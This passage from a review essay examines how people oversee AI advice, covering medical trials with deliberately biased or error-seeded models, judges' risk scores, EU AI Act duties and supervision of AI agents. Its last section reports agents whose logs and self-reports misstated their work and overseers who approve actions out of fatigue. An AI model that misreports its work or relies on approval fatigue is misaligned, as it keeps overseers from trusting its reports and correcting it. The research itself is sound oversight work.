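Designers can also show only part of an answer. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people caught more errors when checking took little effort. In the small study by Sun and colleagues, letting people decide when to open the AI's reasoning made no clear difference.

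Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, and Spillner and colleagues suggest asking people to decide first only when the AI's confidence is low. Selective use would save time and probably annoy people less. But asking people to decide first only when confidence is low would not help with errors the AI makes with high confidence, which people are especially likely to accept.

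### People with AI against the better of the two

Most of the experiments above compare one way of presenting advice with another. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) instead compared people working with AI to either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 percent intervals.

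| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually helps people, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

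In two tasks from one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People distinguishing fake hotel reviews from genuine ones were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

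Results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (+0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Haag's meta-analysis is a better guide to what explanations add because it compared people with and without them within the same studies. The 2026 analysis also made a less favourable comparison, with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, but this rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effects because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents did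 the searching, screening and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Studies in which people and AI divided the work had better results on both comparisons in 2026. This is also an association, not proof of cause, and in 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task in advance. The result raises the possibility that some organisations would gain more by giving people the parts they do best than by asking them to check everything the AI produces. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and a hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy if its doctors caught the most dangerous errors.

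### The designs compared

The table includes several designs from earlier sections. It compares each design with the same AI output shown without it, and a dash means no clear evidence. The comprehension column is nearly empty because experiments on checking rarely test what people understood.

| Design | Comprehension | Trust | Overreliance | Underreliance | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
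| Cognitive forcing, three designs combined | – | No clear change | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher | 30 seconds per case in one design | Moderate for one task (Buçinca and colleagues), mixed elsewhere |
| Deciding first | – | No clear change overall | Higher in one study, unchanged in another | – | About 10 seconds per case | Mixed (Spillner and colleagues; Agudo and colleagues) |
| Questions about the AI's plan | – | – | No clear change | No clear change | An extra step | Weak and inconsistent (Ghosh and colleagues) |
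| General disclaimer | – | Rated less helpful | Perhaps lower | No clear change | Very small | Weak, one task of two (Bo and colleagues) |
| Highlighting uncertain words | – | Rated less accurate and less helpful | Lower on logic questions | Perhaps higher | Moderate | Weak (Bo and colleagues) |
| Leaving out the final answer | – | Rated less helpful | Lower | Higher on estimates | Up to nearly double | Moderate that it lowers acceptance (Bo and colleagues) |
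| Chart of past performance | – | – | – | – | – | Very weak (Chen, Luo and Sra) |
| Practice with planted errors | – | – | – | – | – | None |
| Withholding some advice | – | – | – | Lower among self-rated experts, perhaps higher among others | – | Weak, correct advice only (Wolczynski and colleagues) |
| Showing the model's formula | Better | – | Higher on unusual cases | No clear change | – | Moderate (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) |
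| Explanation that makes errors easy to see | – | – | Lower on hard tasks | – | – | Moderate, artificial tasks (Vasconcelos and colleagues) |
| Arguments for and against | – | – | Perhaps lower | Perhaps lower | More to read | Weak (Palod and colleagues) |
| Sources | – | – | Lower | – | Time to open them | Weak to moderate (Kim and colleagues) |
| Wording matched to confidence | – | Better calibrated | – | – | – | Moderate for trust, no gain in accuracy (Steyvers and colleagues) |

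## Oversight by professionals and officials

Most participants in the experiments on interface designs were online workers judging invented cases for a few dollars. Doctors and caseworkers know their subject far better and are accountable for the result, which should help them catch an AI's errors. But they often work under time pressure, which should make errors easier to miss, and most have no more training in machine learning than the online workers.

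### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether hospital clinicians would notice that an AI was biased. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

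Participants judged two cases alone and six with an AI's ratings. Three of the six had ratings from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three had ratings from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw a heatmap, an image explanation showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| Help with the diagnosis | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
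|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not undo the harm done by the biased model. Clinicians using that model were about 2 points more accurate with heatmaps than without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a gain of about 7 points, the top of the 95 percent interval, would have left them about 4 points less accurate than they were alone.

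*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians had to realise that the model was using bone as a sign of age, which is hard to see because the ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray. They knew a lot about pneumonia, but to interpret the heatmaps they also needed to know how image models go wrong.

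Experience gives professionals some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave everyone an early reason to trust the system.

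### Doctors using language models

Trials from 2025 and 2026 have used chatbots, which give their reasons in prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

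Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no group without the course, which may have prevented some errors.

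Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether cues about a chatbot's accuracy help doctors notice its errors. The 72 doctors, who were trained in AI, saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

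This is encouraging because the light helps doctors choose which cases to check. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and there is no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, three similar models may well make it too, which would turn the light green. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the light contributed.

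*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The researchers left GPT-4's errors uncorrected.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
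|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first listed | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step version gave a statistically clear gain over no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. It may have helped compared with the list of five, but radiologists who saw hardly any explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the full reasoning.

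The step-by-step group also received better advice. Its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but was no longer clear when the researchers kept only cases on which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. The poor result for the lists is more striking. Unlike the prediction sets described earlier, the lists always had five entries, so their length did not indicate how unsure the model was.

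### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

Clinicians can doubt AI advice without rejecting it. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point trust scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16 percent of the correct ones.

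These rates give a d' of about 1.0, so the clinicians told right advice from wrong better than online workers did in most of the experiments above. They were still too willing to accept the AI's advice. The screen showed after every case whether the AI had been right, so they could have learned by keeping count that it was wrong about half the time. One of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit, but the cases also differed, so the study can't isolate the effect of time pressure. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which slightly overstates the clinicians' performance.

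Physicians can find it hard to learn from patients' outcomes that an AI's labels are wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely responsive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70 percent recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. Physicians treated 89 percent of the "highly responsive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

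In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore 0, but the physicians gave ratings of 68 and 47.

Following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. A physician who treated 27 of 30 "highly responsive" patients saw only three untreated ones, too few to tell whether the drug worked. Recovery rates among treated patients could have exposed the false labels, but with so few patients in each group, a 14-point gap would often arise by chance. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that following a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease. The physicians' mistake is therefore more excusable than it seems from the summary figures, but hospital doctors could make the same mistake with a real drug.

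Most of the randomised evidence on language models and diagnosis comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes written by doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison would not show whether doctors caught the occasional wrong assessment.

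### Judges and risk scores

Some American judges see a risk score when they decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to be released before trial. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to count because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court.

Imai and colleagues dealt with this by providing the scores in a random selection of one judge's cases. For example, suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with scores and 1,000 without, and imposes cash bail in 300 of each. Of the 700 people released without bail in each group, 100 miss court or commit a crime when the judge has no scores, and 80 do when the judge has them. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would miss court or commit a crime if released. With scores, the judge must therefore have imposed bail on about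 20 more of these people and 20 fewer who didn't need it, making about 40 fewer mistakes.

In the real trial, the scores did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Imai and others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found little overall effect on the decisions. It also found hints that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. An average effect close to zero can therefore include changes that matter to particular defendants.

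This differs from the clinical trials, where bad advice changed many diagnoses. A judge who already knows the defendant's record may learn little from a score that summarises it. One judge is a narrow basis for a general claim, but *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, also concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Making a tool more transparent will not help or harm officials much if they largely ignore it.

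### Caseworkers who overrode wrong scores

Workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records into one risk score, with guidelines that strongly encourage investigating the highest-scoring cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that workers were less likely to follow a score when a technical fault had made it wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

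They could do this because they had also heard what the caller reported and could look at records of the family's earlier contact with child welfare services and the courts. A low score would look odd beside an alarming call and a long history. The result shows only that workers' decisions followed the real risk more closely than the displayed score did, not that they caught every faulty score.

Explanations of the tool probably contributed little. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research in which the same county's workers received minimal information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and played a game together to work out how it behaved. It also describes a study which found that following the tool's scores alone would have produced racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that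 each override was right. The technical fault provides firmer evidence because researchers could recalculate what the score should have been.

The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues also had independent information, yet the biased model misled them. Access to other evidence is therefore not enough to protect users from a model's errors. The Allegheny workers had used their tool for real decisions and had learned to doubt it, whereas the clinicians used theirs for six cases. The errors also differed, since a high pneumonia rating for an 80-year-old looks plausible.

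### What Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act require

The AI Act makes this kind of checking a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers, the organisations that use a system, clear and comprehensible instructions. These must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people and help deployers interpret the output.

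This document is close to a model card with legal force, but it must suit a stated purpose. A benefits office, for example, should learn from it how the tool performs on benefit claims.

Article 14 covers the person who oversees the system. Its design must enable that person, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
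- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure

A provider can build a stop button and test that it works. Enabling someone to remain aware of automation bias is much harder, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require providers to show that overseers catch mistakes.

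Neither article applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment postponed the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same date. High-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted before adoption that the proposal changed the timing of these duties but not their content.

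Systems already on the market when the rules begin are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later. Orrick gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A city that buys a screening tool in 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties apply.

### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume abilities people lack. People follow wrong advice, override right advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. Green thinks the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to its human supervisor, who takes the blame when it fails. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned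 oversight works, and that the public be able to review both.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people fail because organisations give them an impossible job. Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. On this view, Green has shown that careless oversight fails, and the remedy is to oversee more carefully.

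The evidence for this reply is stronger on authority than on training. Authority seems to matter, because the Allegheny workers could act on their doubts, though sometimes only with a supervisor's consent. Doctors with twenty hours of training were still vulnerable to planted errors, and those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did better when they were also warned about the particular case. Teaching people what automation bias is may help less than giving them practice at spotting the errors a particular system makes.

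The number of overseers an office needs depends partly on how long each check takes. If a benefits office uses AI to draft 400 decisions a day and one overseer has seven hours to check them, she has about a minute for each. If a careful check takes ten minutes, the office needs nine or ten overseers, which might cost as much as having people make the decisions without AI.

Overseers also need to know what their job is. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants supervised an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. Later they proposed checking mainly the tests the AI seemed more likely to misgrade, such as those with unusual answers or scores of zero or full marks, and tests where a student would fail if the AI gave too few points. This would save a lot of time, but it would miss errors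 in ordinary-looking tests.

Green's strongest claim, that people can't perform this oversight role, goes too far given what happened in Allegheny. His demand for evidence in advance that oversight works is harder to dismiss. An office that believes its authority, training and staffing are adequate could test this by planting errors and checking whether staff catch them.

### Supervising agents through logs and approvals

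AI agents change what people have to check. An agent may visit twenty websites or edit a dozen files before it returns an answer, and its supervisor sees a log of these steps, requests to approve some of them, or both. Recent studies mostly involve programmers and other technology workers, who should find checking an agent's work easier than the general public.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping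 cart, although the cart held only two of them.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants identified 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy down the wrong number, which a flowchart would not show. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

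For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log in a new display. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 percent with the ordinary log, a difference of two answers out of 48. They found errors in about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants may have taken these ticks for independent checks.

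Supervisors catch errors much more reliably when the errors are visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a check on screen, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Time spent and buttons clicked are therefore poor measures of oversight, because participants could be active and still miss defects.

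Approval requests raise a separate problem, because an action can do damage that never appears in the finished work. An agent might read a file of passwords while writing good code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

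Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more requests. A survey can't show that awareness makes people careless. The sample was also not representative, and people may underreport careless habits.

Designers should be cautious about treating past approvals as a sign of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A product that stops asking about an action after someone has approved it twenty times could be relying on approvals given out of fatigue. The study also recommends showing whether an action can be undone and letting users rule out a whole approach instead of refusing one step at a time.

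When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, the developers mostly cited being able to limit, observe or reverse the agents' actions. Blocking access to password files, for example, protects a developer who has stopped reading the agent's requests, but it also prevents the agent from doing legitimate tasks that need those files.
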